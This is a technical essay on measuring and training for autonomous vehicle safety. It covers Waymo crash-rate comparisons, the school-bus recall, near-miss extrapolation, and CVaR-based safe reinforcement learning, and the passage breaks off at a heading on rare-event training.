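*Driving to Safety* treats mileage as the only evidence of safety. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a posting to a system-safety mailing list, argues that road miles should add to the confidence developers already have from their earlier precautions. Suppose earlier tests justify an 80% probability that a car's death rate is 0.2 per 100 million miles and a 20% probability that it is 3. After 100 million miles without a death, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of the higher rate from 20% to 1.5%. This result depends on which rates are considered at the start. A fleet with a death rate of 1.5 per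 100 million miles would have a 22% chance of the same clean record, so the test would be weak evidence against that rate.

### Waymo's crash rates

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet, Waymo's forerunner, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, studied 56.7 million rider-only miles driven through January 2025. They took Waymo's crashes from reports required by NHTSA's Standing General Order. For the human benchmark, they used police-reported crashes and state mileage data, matched to Waymo's vehicle types, road types and locations.

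Waymo's rate was significantly lower for all three outcomes: any reported injury, an airbag deployment, and a suspected serious injury or death. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, with 96% fewer injury crashes (confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment (76% to 98%). Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less frequent. None of the 11 crash types showed a significant increase.

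Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences on its safety website.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

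These counts are high enough to show large reductions in all three outcomes, provided the benchmarks are sound. If we treat the benchmark as exact, the reduction in injury crashes is about 79% to 85%. The count of three serious-injury crashes is compatible with a true average of 0.6 to 8.8, so that reduction could be from 85% to 99%.

The evidence is weaker for individual cities and crash types. Waymo has had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, but by the rule of three, a count of zero is convincing only if human drivers would be expected to have at least three. At the benchmark rate, they would have about ten in Los Angeles, 3.6 in Austin and 1.9 in Atlanta, so the zero in Atlanta is not yet convincing. Front-to-rear crashes account for 88 of the 183 injury crashes, and Waymo has only 48% fewer of them than the benchmark. Among crashes in which an airbag deployed,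 the differences in head-on crashes (9 against 13) and secondary crashes (19 against 30) are not statistically significant.

Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes, and it doesn't list them separately. Its serious-injury category includes deaths, so at most three of the crashes counted there were fatal, though Waymo classes a crash as unknown when it cannot obtain the police report in time. At the national rate of 1.10 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, we would expect three over the same distance. If Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes, the upper limit on their rate would be about 1.1 per 100 million miles, roughly the national average. If they had been in three, the upper limit would be 2.9. The appropriate benchmark for these city streets may differ from the national rate, but there would still be little evidence on deaths.

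### How far the benchmark could be wrong

Waymo's own researchers make these comparisons, using mileage the company supplies. However, crash reporting is compulsory and the reports are public. Waymo lets anyone download the data, and its methods have passed peer review.

NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that outside analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer safety equipment in Waymo's vehicles explains little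 of the difference.

The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. A sober, attentive driver would be a stricter standard, but Waymo says nobody knows how many miles such people drive. Alcohol-impaired drivers are involved in 30% of road deaths. If removing them lowered the expected number of serious-injury crashes by the same percentage, it would fall from 58 to about 41, and Waymo's three would still be 93% fewer.

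Human drivers also leave many crashes unreported. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo raises its human benchmark for them. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the other two benchmarks, which probably makes the human record look better than it is.

Crash rates vary by place, so Waymo weights the human benchmark by the areas where its cars drive. The benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so the benchmark is too low if robotaxis do a larger share of their driving then than people do, and too high if they do a smaller share. Errors of all kinds would together have to make the benchmark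 5.6 times too high to cancel the whole reduction in injury crashes. For front-to-rear crashes, a factor of 1.9 would be enough.

The comparison doesn't cover freeways or snow. It also leaves out crashes that a Waymo car may have contributed to without making contact, because police data on human drivers omit vehicles in that role too. For example, if a robotaxi stops suddenly and two cars behind it collide without touching it, the comparison doesn't count the crash.

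Waymo's software changed throughout the count. Nearly 80% of the miles came after January 2025, so the average mostly reflects recent releases, but a bad release could still go unnoticed in it. NHTSA reported in October 2025 that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. At that mileage, a release with the average crash rate would have about six injury crashes in a month. If a new release doubled that rate, the increase to 12 would probably be noticed. If it doubled the rate of serious-injury crashes, the expected number would rise from 0.1 to 0.2, and there would most likely be none that month.

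Other operators are harder to compare this way. NHTSA's reporting order applies to all of them, but a crash rate can't be calculated without the matching mileage. David Zuby, chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, welcomed Waymo's publication of both crash and mileage data and said he hoped other companies would do the same.

### School buses and the average crash rate

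Passing a stopped school bus is illegal and dangerous, but it seldom ends in a crash, so it barely affects the rates above. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a school bus from a side street while children were getting off. The car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus and past its extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), in which it judged that similar incidents had probably happened before, given how far the fleet was driving.

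By late November, Austin's school district had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, according to an email from an NHTSA official (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). The district told CBS News that Waymo refused (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). Atlanta's public schools knew of six more cases.

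Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the regulator, NHTSA. Its cars already had a feature to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, such as public buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car that was stopping or had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because its software classified it as obstructing the bus. These cars were already yielding to the bus, so the fault lay in how two software functions interacted, and more recordings of school buses might not have prevented it.

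Waymo noticed an increase in such passes in October and updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. In December, it formally recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. It attributed 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

The passes continued after the update. The Austin district told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December. According to the NTSB, a Waymo car in Austin stopped near a bus on 12 January 2026 and asked a remote assistant whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car passed the bus, as did five other vehicles. The assistant's error was a different immediate cause from the one in the recall.

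NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 on 6 November 2026 to examine whether the update worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles and is not a finding that the update failed. The blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), by Bot Mutiny, notes that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential.

The update could have reduced illegal passes even if most of them happened after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, from mid-September to mid-November. Suppose NHTSA's count also covers 36 school weeks after the update. If the weekly number of illegal passes had stayed the same, 80% would have happened after the update. If the weekly number had fallen by 70%, that share would still be about 55%. Growth in the number of cars would push the share higher.

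Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March 2026 is equally hard to interpret. Suppose its cars met 3,000 stopped school buses a week for the next 20 school weeks. By the rule of three, no citations in 60,000 encounters would put the citation rate below one in 20,000. But if only one illegal pass in ten led to a citation, the upper limit on the rate of illegal passes would be one in 2,000. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. Combined with a complete count of illegal passes before and after the update, those figures would show whether the rate of illegal passes per encounter had fallen.

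A fleet can have a good overall crash rate despite a persistent failure of this kind because the rate combines every type of situation, weighted by exposure. Suppose Waymo's cars illegally pass three school buses a week for 40 weeks of the year, and one pass in 1,000 injures someone. That adds 0.12 injury crashes a year to the 70 or so that Waymo would have at two million miles a week, an increase of less than 0.2%. By comparison, intersection crashes account for 389 of the 841 injury crashes that the benchmark predicts and Waymo avoided. The overall rate is the right figure for estimating total injuries in a city, but a school district needs the failure rate per stopped bus.

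Other recalls have concerned particular scenarios. In one from 2026, NHTSA said that Waymo's software might slow for standing water on a higher-speed road and then drive into it. Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it developed a remedy. It stopped its cars from using freeways before the June recall over closed construction zones, and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June after a software update. Waymo's published crash comparison covers only surface streets, so it would not reflect the construction-zone failure however often it occurred.

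### Inferring crashes from near misses

Crashes too rare to count might still be predictable from near misses. In place of crashes, engineers record surrogate safety measures, such as the lowest time to collision (TTC) in an encounter. Post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there, works better when paths cross.

The simplest method assumes a fixed ratio, such as one crash for every 1,000 near misses. Waymo's figures give reason to doubt such ratios, at least between mild and severe crashes. In the human benchmark, one injury crash in 18 involves a serious injury or death. At that ratio, about ten of Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have been that severe, but only three were. Chance alone would produce a shortfall this large less than 1% of the time. Part of the gap may come from differences in how Waymo and the police record injuries.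 If ratios from human driving overestimate severe crashes for one automated system, they could underestimate them for another.

Extreme value theory estimates the ratio from the near misses themselves. Songchitruksa and Tarko applied it to crashes at intersections in 2006. For a wide range of distributions, values beyond a sufficiently extreme threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, which has only two parameters. If we take encounters with a TTC below a threshold $u$ and treat a TTC of zero as a crash, the probability that a near miss becomes a crash is

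$$P(\text{crash} \mid \text{TTC} < u) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale $\sigma$ describes how far near misses typically fall below the threshold, and the shape $\xi$ describes how quickly more extreme ones become rarer. When $\xi$ is zero, the formula reduces to $e^{-u/\sigma}$.

Suppose a fleet records 2,000 encounters with a TTC below 1.5 seconds in 10 million miles, and they fall below that threshold by 0.2 seconds on average. If $\xi$ is zero, the crash probability per near miss is $e^{-7.5}$, or about one in 1,800. With 200 near misses per million miles, this gives 0.11 crashes per million miles. Small changes in the shape have a large effect:

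| Shape $\xi$ | Crash probability per near miss | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 1 in 12,100 | 0.017 |
| 0 | 1 in 1,800 | 0.11 |
| 0.05 | 1 in 580 | 0.34 |

With 2,000 near misses, the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.02. Allowing for errors in both parameters, the 95% interval for the crash rate runs from roughly 0.04 to 0.29 per million miles. That is about as precise as a count of four crashes, which would take 36 million miles of driving. The extrapolation cuts the driving needed by a factor of nearly four, if the same curve holds from 1.5 seconds down to zero.

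This assumption may not hold, because near misses and crashes can have different causes. In most of the 2,000 near misses, the car might have detected a vehicle but braked late. Suppose that once in 10 million miles, on average, the car's sensors miss a stationary lorry and the car hits it without braking. This would add 0.1 crashes per million miles and nearly double the true crash rate. But a 10-million-mile record would have a 37% chance of containing no such crash, and the late-braking cases would provide no evidence of the sensor failure.

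The same problem affects comparisons between software versions. If an update makes the car keep longer gaps, near misses may fall by half while crashes caused by undetected vehicles continue at the same rate. Engineers can reduce this error by fitting a separate curve for each type of conflict, but each curve is then based on fewer near misses.

A predicted collision may also be trivial. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. An extrapolation to a TTC of zero would count these the same as a crash at 40 mph, so estimating injuries also requires a model of impact speed. Operators can check collision predictions against minor collisions, which are common enough to count. If the two agreed, that would support the method for minor collisions, but fatal crashes could still have causes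 that are absent from the near misses.

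## Average cost, worst-case cost and the objectives of safe reinforcement learning

Crash records and simulations measure how safe a finished policy is. To train a policy by reinforcement learning (RL), developers must first express in numbers how bad a crash is compared with a late arrival. They must also decide whether to limit average or worst-case harm.

### The crash rate implied by a reward

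The simplest objective is a single reward that includes a penalty for crashing. The size of the penalty sets an exchange rate between crashes and completed trips. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, show how to calculate it. They compare the total reward $G$ of three trips. In one the car stays parked, in one it arrives safely, and in one it crashes halfway. Driving and staying parked are equally good on average when the probability $p$ of arriving satisfies

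$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{arrive}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

At that point the car completes $p/(1-p)$ trips for every crash. The trip with the crash covers half the distance, so the car travels $p/(1-p) + 0.5$ trip lengths per crash.

Suppose a policy receives 100 points for completing a 10-kilometre trip, −1,000 for crashing and 0 for staying parked. It breaks even if it completes 10 trips for every crash, which is about one crash per 105 kilometres. A policy that crashed every 110 kilometres would therefore score higher on average than one that stayed parked. The average American vehicle is in one police-reported crash per 301,000 miles, or about 484,000 kilometres. Raising the break-even distance to that level would require a crash penalty of about 4.8 million points.

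The break-even point shows how many crashes the designer's numbers would allow if the only alternative were not to drive. It doesn't predict how a trained policy will drive, because a policy that can avoid crashes without giving up trips earns more by doing so.

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on RL for driving and could calculate these returns for nine of them, published between 2017 and 2020. Seven of the nine rewards gave a higher total to crashing halfway than to staying parked. The other two ranked the trips correctly but still had very lenient break-even points. By a rough estimate, even the strictest reward would score driving above parking for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. These were research projects in which a crash harmed nobody, and one was a racing game. But a policy trained on such a reward could maximise it and still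 be far too dangerous for a road.

Thirteen of the 19 papers also rewarded particular ways of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane. These rewards speed up learning but can work against safety. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

One reason to keep the crash penalty small is that an untrained policy crashes constantly and, under a severe penalty, may learn to stay still. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. This deals with the early stage of training, but later, when crashes are rare, the large penalty produces the huge variance that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues derived.

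### Limiting cost instead of pricing it

Safe RL keeps harm separate from reward. Its usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). In a Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost of zero or more at each step and a budget $d$. With $R$ for the total reward of an episode and $C$ for its total cost, the problem is

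$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d$$

If a crash costs 1 and everything else costs 0, the expected cost per trip is the probability of a crash. A designer who will accept one crash in 48,400 trips can therefore set the cost budget to 1/48,400 directly, without working out what penalty would produce that crash rate.

The budget limits only the average cost across episodes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy with a cost of 0 in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but in one episode in ten its cost is four times the budget.

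Most training programs enforce the constraint by the Lagrangian method, which turns it into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C] - d)$$

The program raises $\lambda$ while the measured mean cost is above the budget and lowers it while the mean is below. In the example, the mean is 15 below the budget, so the program would lower the penalty despite the ten bad episodes. When the policy is a neural network, the method doesn't guarantee that even the mean will end up within the budget.

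Rare crashes make these adjustments erratic. Suppose the budget is one crash per million episodes and the policy crashes twice per million. In 98% of batches of 10,000 episodes, the program would record no crash and lower $\lambda$ slightly. In most of the others, it would record one crash, an apparent rate 100 times the budget, and raise $\lambda$ by 99 times the amount it lowers it after a batch with no crash. The adjustments are correct on average, but they take a great many batches to average out.

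Three other constraints look beyond the mean. A chance constraint limits the share of episodes that exceed the budget. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost within the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes:

$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\,du$$

where $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a share $u$ of episodes stays at or below. An almost-sure constraint requires every episode to stay within the budget, apart from events of probability zero. The table applies each constraint to the policy with ten bad episodes.

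| Constraint | Formula | Value for this policy | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | $\mathbb{E}[C] \le 25$ | 10 | Yes |
| Chance constraint at 10% | $P(C > 25) \le 0.1$ | 10% | Yes, just |
| CVaR of the worst 10% | $\text{CVaR}_{0.1}(C) \le 25$ | 100 | No |
| Almost-sure | $P(C \le 25) = 1$ | 90% | No |

The chance constraint doesn't account for how far an episode exceeds the budget, so this policy would still pass if each bad episode cost 10,000. CVaR includes the excess, but a policy can still pass when some episodes exceed the budget. For example, if the worst ten episodes were one at 100 and nine at 10, their average would be 19 and the policy would pass. A policy that satisfies the CVaR limit also satisfies the chance constraint in the table, because the worst 10% can't average 25 or less if more than 10% of episodes exceed 25.

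Sauté RL, a method from 2022, aims to satisfy the almost-sure constraint by adding the unspent share of the budget $d$ to the state. This share starts at 1 and falls by $c_t/d$ when a step costs $c_t$. If it drops below zero, the training program replaces the reward with a penalty. The policy can therefore learn to become more careful as the budget runs out. An almost-sure limit suits costs that the car alone controls, such as those for exceeding a speed limit. No policy could satisfy such a limit on crashes, since another driver can hit any car.

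### Tail costs in simulated robot tasks

Tetteh and Fleming measured the mean and tail costs of five standard safe RL algorithms on Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks. In the navigation tasks, a robot moves among hazards and incurs a cost at each step on which it violates a safety rule. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps, and the cost budget is 25. After training, each policy ran for 100 episodes, and the CVaR is the average cost of the ten worst episodes.

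| Algorithm | Task | Return | Mean cost | CVaR, worst 10% | Multiple of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| FOCOPS | PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
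| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointButton1 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

In the worst tenth of episodes, the cost was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Eight of the nine results also exceeded the budget on average, so the algorithms mostly failed to meet the constraint they were designed for. The exception, CPO, stayed within the budget on average but not in the tail, and it hardly performed the task. Two results on another task, PointPush1, were similar, with mean costs of 8 and 20, tail costs of 76 and 204, and returns of about zero. So no policy in the navigation tests performed its task well and kept its mean cost within the budget while having a dangerous tail.

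Stricter constraints didn't help. In 38 further training runs, Tetteh and Fleming tried four approaches:

- a critic that predicts which states can still lead to safe outcomes, with the reward switched off in the others
- the remaining budget as part of the state, as in Sauté RL
- a Lagrangian weight that responds to the ten latest episodes' tail costs
- a critic that estimates the CVaR of each action

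As the penalties grew stronger, the return fell towards zero while the CVaR stayed above about 130. One explanation in the paper is that the hazards lie where the robot has to go. That could explain the lost return but hardly the remaining cost. The hazards in PointGoal1 don't move, so a robot that stood still would presumably incur little cost, but the training seems not to have found even that solution.

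The tail was controllable in the locomotion tasks, where a simulated body runs and incurs a cost on every step above a speed limit. OQ-SAC, which Tetteh and Fleming adapted from an earlier method, penalises the CVaR and explores actions that might combine high reward with low cost. On the HalfCheetah task, it had a return of 2,868 and no cost, while SAC-Lagrangian had a return of 3,255 and a CVaR of 597. OQ-SAC kept the tail within the budget in every run on three of the four tasks, and in four of five runs on the other.

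This success did not depend on the CVaR penalty. A version of OQ-SAC that penalised the mean cost also kept the tail within the budget in every run on both tasks where the researchers tested it. Ordinary Lagrangian methods trained with a lower budget did so too, in single runs. Under each successful policy, nearly all episodes were safe and earned a high return, compared with only 7% of OQ-SAC's episodes on PointButton1. A robot can obey a speed limit by slowing down, which may be easier to learn than a route through hazards that change position in every episode.

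The number of hazards also seems to matter. In single runs on PointGoal1 with one, four and eight hazards, the return stayed near 27 while the CVaR rose from 41 to 82 to 177. With 16 hazards, the CVaR was 397 and the return fell to 7. The run with two hazards didn't fit this pattern.

Most of the main results come from three training runs, and each CVaR was estimated from ten episodes. Every task with a controllable tail was a locomotion task, so some other difference between the two groups of tasks could be the cause. The robots received a short list of numbers instead of camera images. Driving is more like navigating among hazards than running below a speed limit, but these tasks are too simple to show whether a driving policy would fail in the same way.

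### How a critic estimates the tail

An ordinary critic estimates one number for each action, the mean future cost. A distributional critic estimates a set of quantiles, such as the costs that 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% of outcomes stay below. Training fits each quantile with an asymmetric loss. If $u$ is the observed cost minus the prediction, the loss for quantile level $\tau$ is

$$\rho_\tau(u) = u\,\big(\tau - \mathbb{1}[u<0]\big)$$

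so an underestimate counts $\tau$ per unit and an overestimate $1-\tau$. Take the policy with a 10% chance of a cost of 100. For the 95% quantile, a prediction of 0 has an average loss of 0.1 × 100 × 0.95, or 9.5, and a prediction of 100 has a loss of 0.9 × 100 × 0.05, or 4.5. The critic learns to predict 100. For the 85% quantile, the losses are 8.5 and 13.5, and it learns to predict 0.

The program estimates the CVaR by averaging the highest quantiles. OQ-SAC's critics predict 16 quantiles and average the top four, which cover the worst 25% of outcomes. The critics are trained with temporal difference learning, so each target is the cost of one step plus the quantiles predicted for the next state.

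### Why CVaR has no simple recursion

Temporal difference learning relies on a Bellman equation, which calculates the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. This works for the mean because the correctly weighted average of several averages is the overall average, but CVaR doesn't combine this way.

Suppose half of all trips pass a school and the other half take a quiet road. 15% of the school trips have a cost of 100, and all other trips cost nothing. The CVaR for the worst 10% of trips, which is their average cost, is 100 for the school route and 0 for the quiet road. Over all trips, 7.5% cost 100, so the CVaR is 75. This value can't be recovered by averaging the two routes' CVaRs, which gives 50, or by taking the CVaR of those two values, which gives 100.

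Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, call CVaR calculated over whole trips static and CVaR calculated step by step nested. Nested CVaR has a Bellman equation, but it is harder to interpret and often produces overly cautious policies. In the example, it gives 100 instead of 75.

Static CVaR can be rewritten as

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\eta,\,0)\big]\right\}$$

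Only cost above $\eta$ counts in the expectation. If $\eta$ is 30, a manoeuvre with a cost of 20 adds nothing when the trip's cost so far is zero, but adds the full 20 when the trip's cost has already reached 30. The best action therefore depends on the cost so far as well as on the traffic, and a policy based only on the current traffic can't always choose it.

Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that adding the remaining allowance to the state restores a Bellman equation. Their version gives no learning signal until the end of the episode, and it works only if the critic's initial estimate belongs to a narrow class of functions. From ordinary bounded estimates, the calculation converges to zero everywhere, regardless of the actual risk.

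Muni and colleagues instead penalize each step by the amount it adds to the total cost above the allowance. If three steps cost 20, 25 and 5 and the allowance is 30, the penalties are 0, 15 and 5 (ignoring discounting), whereas the older method would give a single penalty of 20 at the end. They prove that this version converges to the right answer from any bounded initial guess. They then divide the allowance into a grid so that a program can learn the values for every level of risk in one run.

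Many distributional methods skip this step. They learn quantiles for each state and choose the action with the best CVaR from that state onward. Muni and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Lim and Malik that policies learned this way are optimal for neither static nor nested CVaR. Such a policy may still be safer than one trained to optimise the mean, but its developers can't claim that it minimises the harm in the worst 10% of trips.

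### CVaR in driving tests

*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies a method of this kind to simulated four-lane intersections without traffic lights. The policy receives the positions and speeds of the surrounding vehicles, which follow a standard driver model. Five critics each estimate the distribution of returns using 32 quantiles, and training maximises the average of the worst 25% of returns. A separate filter corrects actions that would bring the car too close to something. The table gives the percentage of crossings that ended in a collision or a breach of traffic rules, averaged over three training runs.

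| Method | Random destination | Left turn in dense traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic (SAC), mean return | 21.1 | 35.3 |
| SAC with several critics | 15.2 | 28.5 |
| Lagrangian method | 12.4 | 23.1 |
| CVaR critics without the filter | 10.1 | 15.5 |
| CVaR critics with the filter | 4.5 | 7.9 |

CVaR seems to account for part of the improvement. When Li, Yu and colleagues replaced the average of the worst 25% of outcomes with the plain mean, violations increased. When they used the worst 10%, the policy treated normal traffic as highly dangerous and tended to freeze.

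The Lagrangian method in this comparison had a cost budget of 0.2, and each collision cost 5. Ignoring discounting and the smaller costs for near approaches, that budget permits a collision in 4% of crossings, so an explicit budget can be as lenient as a badly designed reward. Even the best result in the table is one violation in 22 crossings, so the experiment covers risks far higher than those of real driving.

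CVaR can also help to choose between paths that another network has already proposed. Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *RiSE-Drive*, add such a step to DrivoR, an existing camera-based planner. For each of 64 candidate paths, their network predicts how well the path would turn out under four possible futures, converts the results into ten quantiles and averages the lowest two as the CVaR. The score is

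$$\text{mean} - 0.5\,(\text{mean} - \text{CVaR}) - 0.1\,\sigma$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of outcomes between the four futures. If we ignore that last term, a path with a mean of 90 and a CVaR of 40 scores 65, and it loses to a path with a mean of 85 and a CVaR of 75, which scores 80.

On the first version of NAVSIM, the score rose from DrivoR's 93.1 to 94.2. It rose from 48.3 to 51.3 on a set of hard scenes from the second version, and from 35.7 to 39.5 in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator built from real recordings. Most of the gain came from predicting outcomes in more detail, while the final step, ranking paths by risk, added 0.3 and 0.7 points on the two NAVSIM tests. Four imagined futures can include a vehicle that fails to give way, but they can't represent the probability of an event that happens once in a million encounters.

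In *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression*, Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025) tested a car-like robot that had to reach a random point in a small simulated arena. They added a CVaR penalty, calculated from recorded safety violations, to the loss of a distributional critic. They report more successes and fewer collisions than with methods that ignore risk. The arena had fixed obstacles and no traffic, so the results are evidence about the training method but have little bearing on road driving.

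### CVaR when crashes are truly rare

All these experiments involve failures in at least several per cent of episodes. Suppose instead that a crash costs $K$ and has probability $p$, which is smaller than $\alpha$, and that nothing else costs anything. The worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes then includes every crash, and crashes make up $p/\alpha$ of it. Therefore

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{pK}{\alpha}$$

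At $\alpha = 0.1$, the CVaR is ten times the mean, so requiring the CVaR to stay below 25 is the same as requiring the mean to stay below 2.5. A developer could therefore get the same result from an ordinary Lagrangian method with a smaller cost limit.

CVaR at 10% can be the same for frequent scrapes and rare disasters. Suppose one policy has a scrape on every tenth trip, with a cost of 1, and another has a crash once in a million trips, with a cost of 100,000. Both have a mean cost of 0.1 and a CVaR of 1. With $\alpha$ at one in 1,000, the first policy's CVaR is still 1, but the second's is 100. With $\alpha$ at one in a million, the second's is 100,000.

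A smaller $\alpha$ therefore expresses the concern about disasters much better, but it doesn't make disasters easier to measure. A developer needs about a million trips to observe the worst millionth of them. A larger $\alpha$ doesn't avoid this, because the estimate is then the crash count multiplied by a constant and is no more accurate than the count. If a crash has a one-in-a-million chance of happening in each episode, 99.99% of 100-episode evaluations like those of Tetteh and Fleming would contain no crash and give a measured CVaR of zero.

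Distributional critics can also miss rare outcomes. The highest of 32 evenly spaced quantiles lies at 98.4%, so if the critic estimates them exactly, an outcome with a probability below one in 64 doesn't affect any of them. In the earlier example, a car pulls into a gap that is too small, and one such move in 100 ends in a crash. A critic with 32 quantiles would rate this move as safe, while a critic that estimates the mean would include one hundredth of the crash penalty. Representing an outcome with a probability of one in a million would take 500,000 evenly spaced quantiles.

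In practice, cost functions usually assign a cost to close approaches as well as crashes. Suppose a tenth of trips include a close pass, with a cost of 20, and one trip in a million ends in a crash, with a cost of 10,000. The CVaR of the worst 10% of trips is then about 20.1, of which crashes contribute 0.1. Training would focus almost entirely on reducing close passes. That helps only with crashes that begin as close passes, so it would do little about the undetected lorry in the earlier near-miss example.

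### Crashes that the data doesn't contain

CVaR describes the tail of a known distribution, but a training program has only an estimate of that distribution. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) use a small simulated driving task to show what can go wrong. A car can reach its target by a long, safe route or by a short one across three hazardous squares. The short route has the higher average reward but ends in a crash about 27% of the time. The agent, the program that chooses the route, can't experiment and has to plan from a fixed set of recordings that covers the safe squares well but each hazardous square only $k$ times.

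An agent that maximised average reward always took the short route. One that minimised CVaR took the long route once the recordings included enough crashes. When they included none, it estimated the crash probability as zero, so it calculated no tail risk for the short route and drove into the hazard. If the three squares are equally dangerous, each causes a crash about 10% of the time, and recordings with five observations of each square have a 21% chance of containing no crashes.

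Löhr and colleagues replace the single estimate with a credal set, which contains every probability that is reasonably compatible with the data. A crash probability $q$ belongs to the set if it explains the recordings nearly as well as the best estimate does. After $k$ observations without a crash, the condition is

$$(1-q)^k \ge \text{cut-off}$$

The largest admissible $q$ with a cut-off of 5% is about $3/k$ for large $k$, which is the rule of three again. The agent plans for the worst probability in the set, so it treats a square with few observations as dangerous. It never crashed in this task, whatever the value of $k$.

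This protection would require a lot of data at real crash rates. Suppose a fleet has recorded 10,000 lane changes of a certain kind without a crash. With the same cut-off, the credal set would still include a crash probability of three in 10,000. An agent that required a probability below one in a million would refuse to make such lane changes until the fleet had recorded about three million of them without a crash.

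## Giving reinforcement learning enough rare events to train on

A policy can't learn to avoid a crash that never happens in training, however heavily its objective penalizes harm. Developers therefore try to give it more dangerous events to train on. They can make these events more likely in the simulator, replay risky moments, train an adversary to create dangerous situations, or simulate enough driving that rare events occur by chance. If danger is more common in training than on the road, the policy may overestimate it and brake or wait when the real risk doesn't justify it.

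### Raising the probability of a rare event

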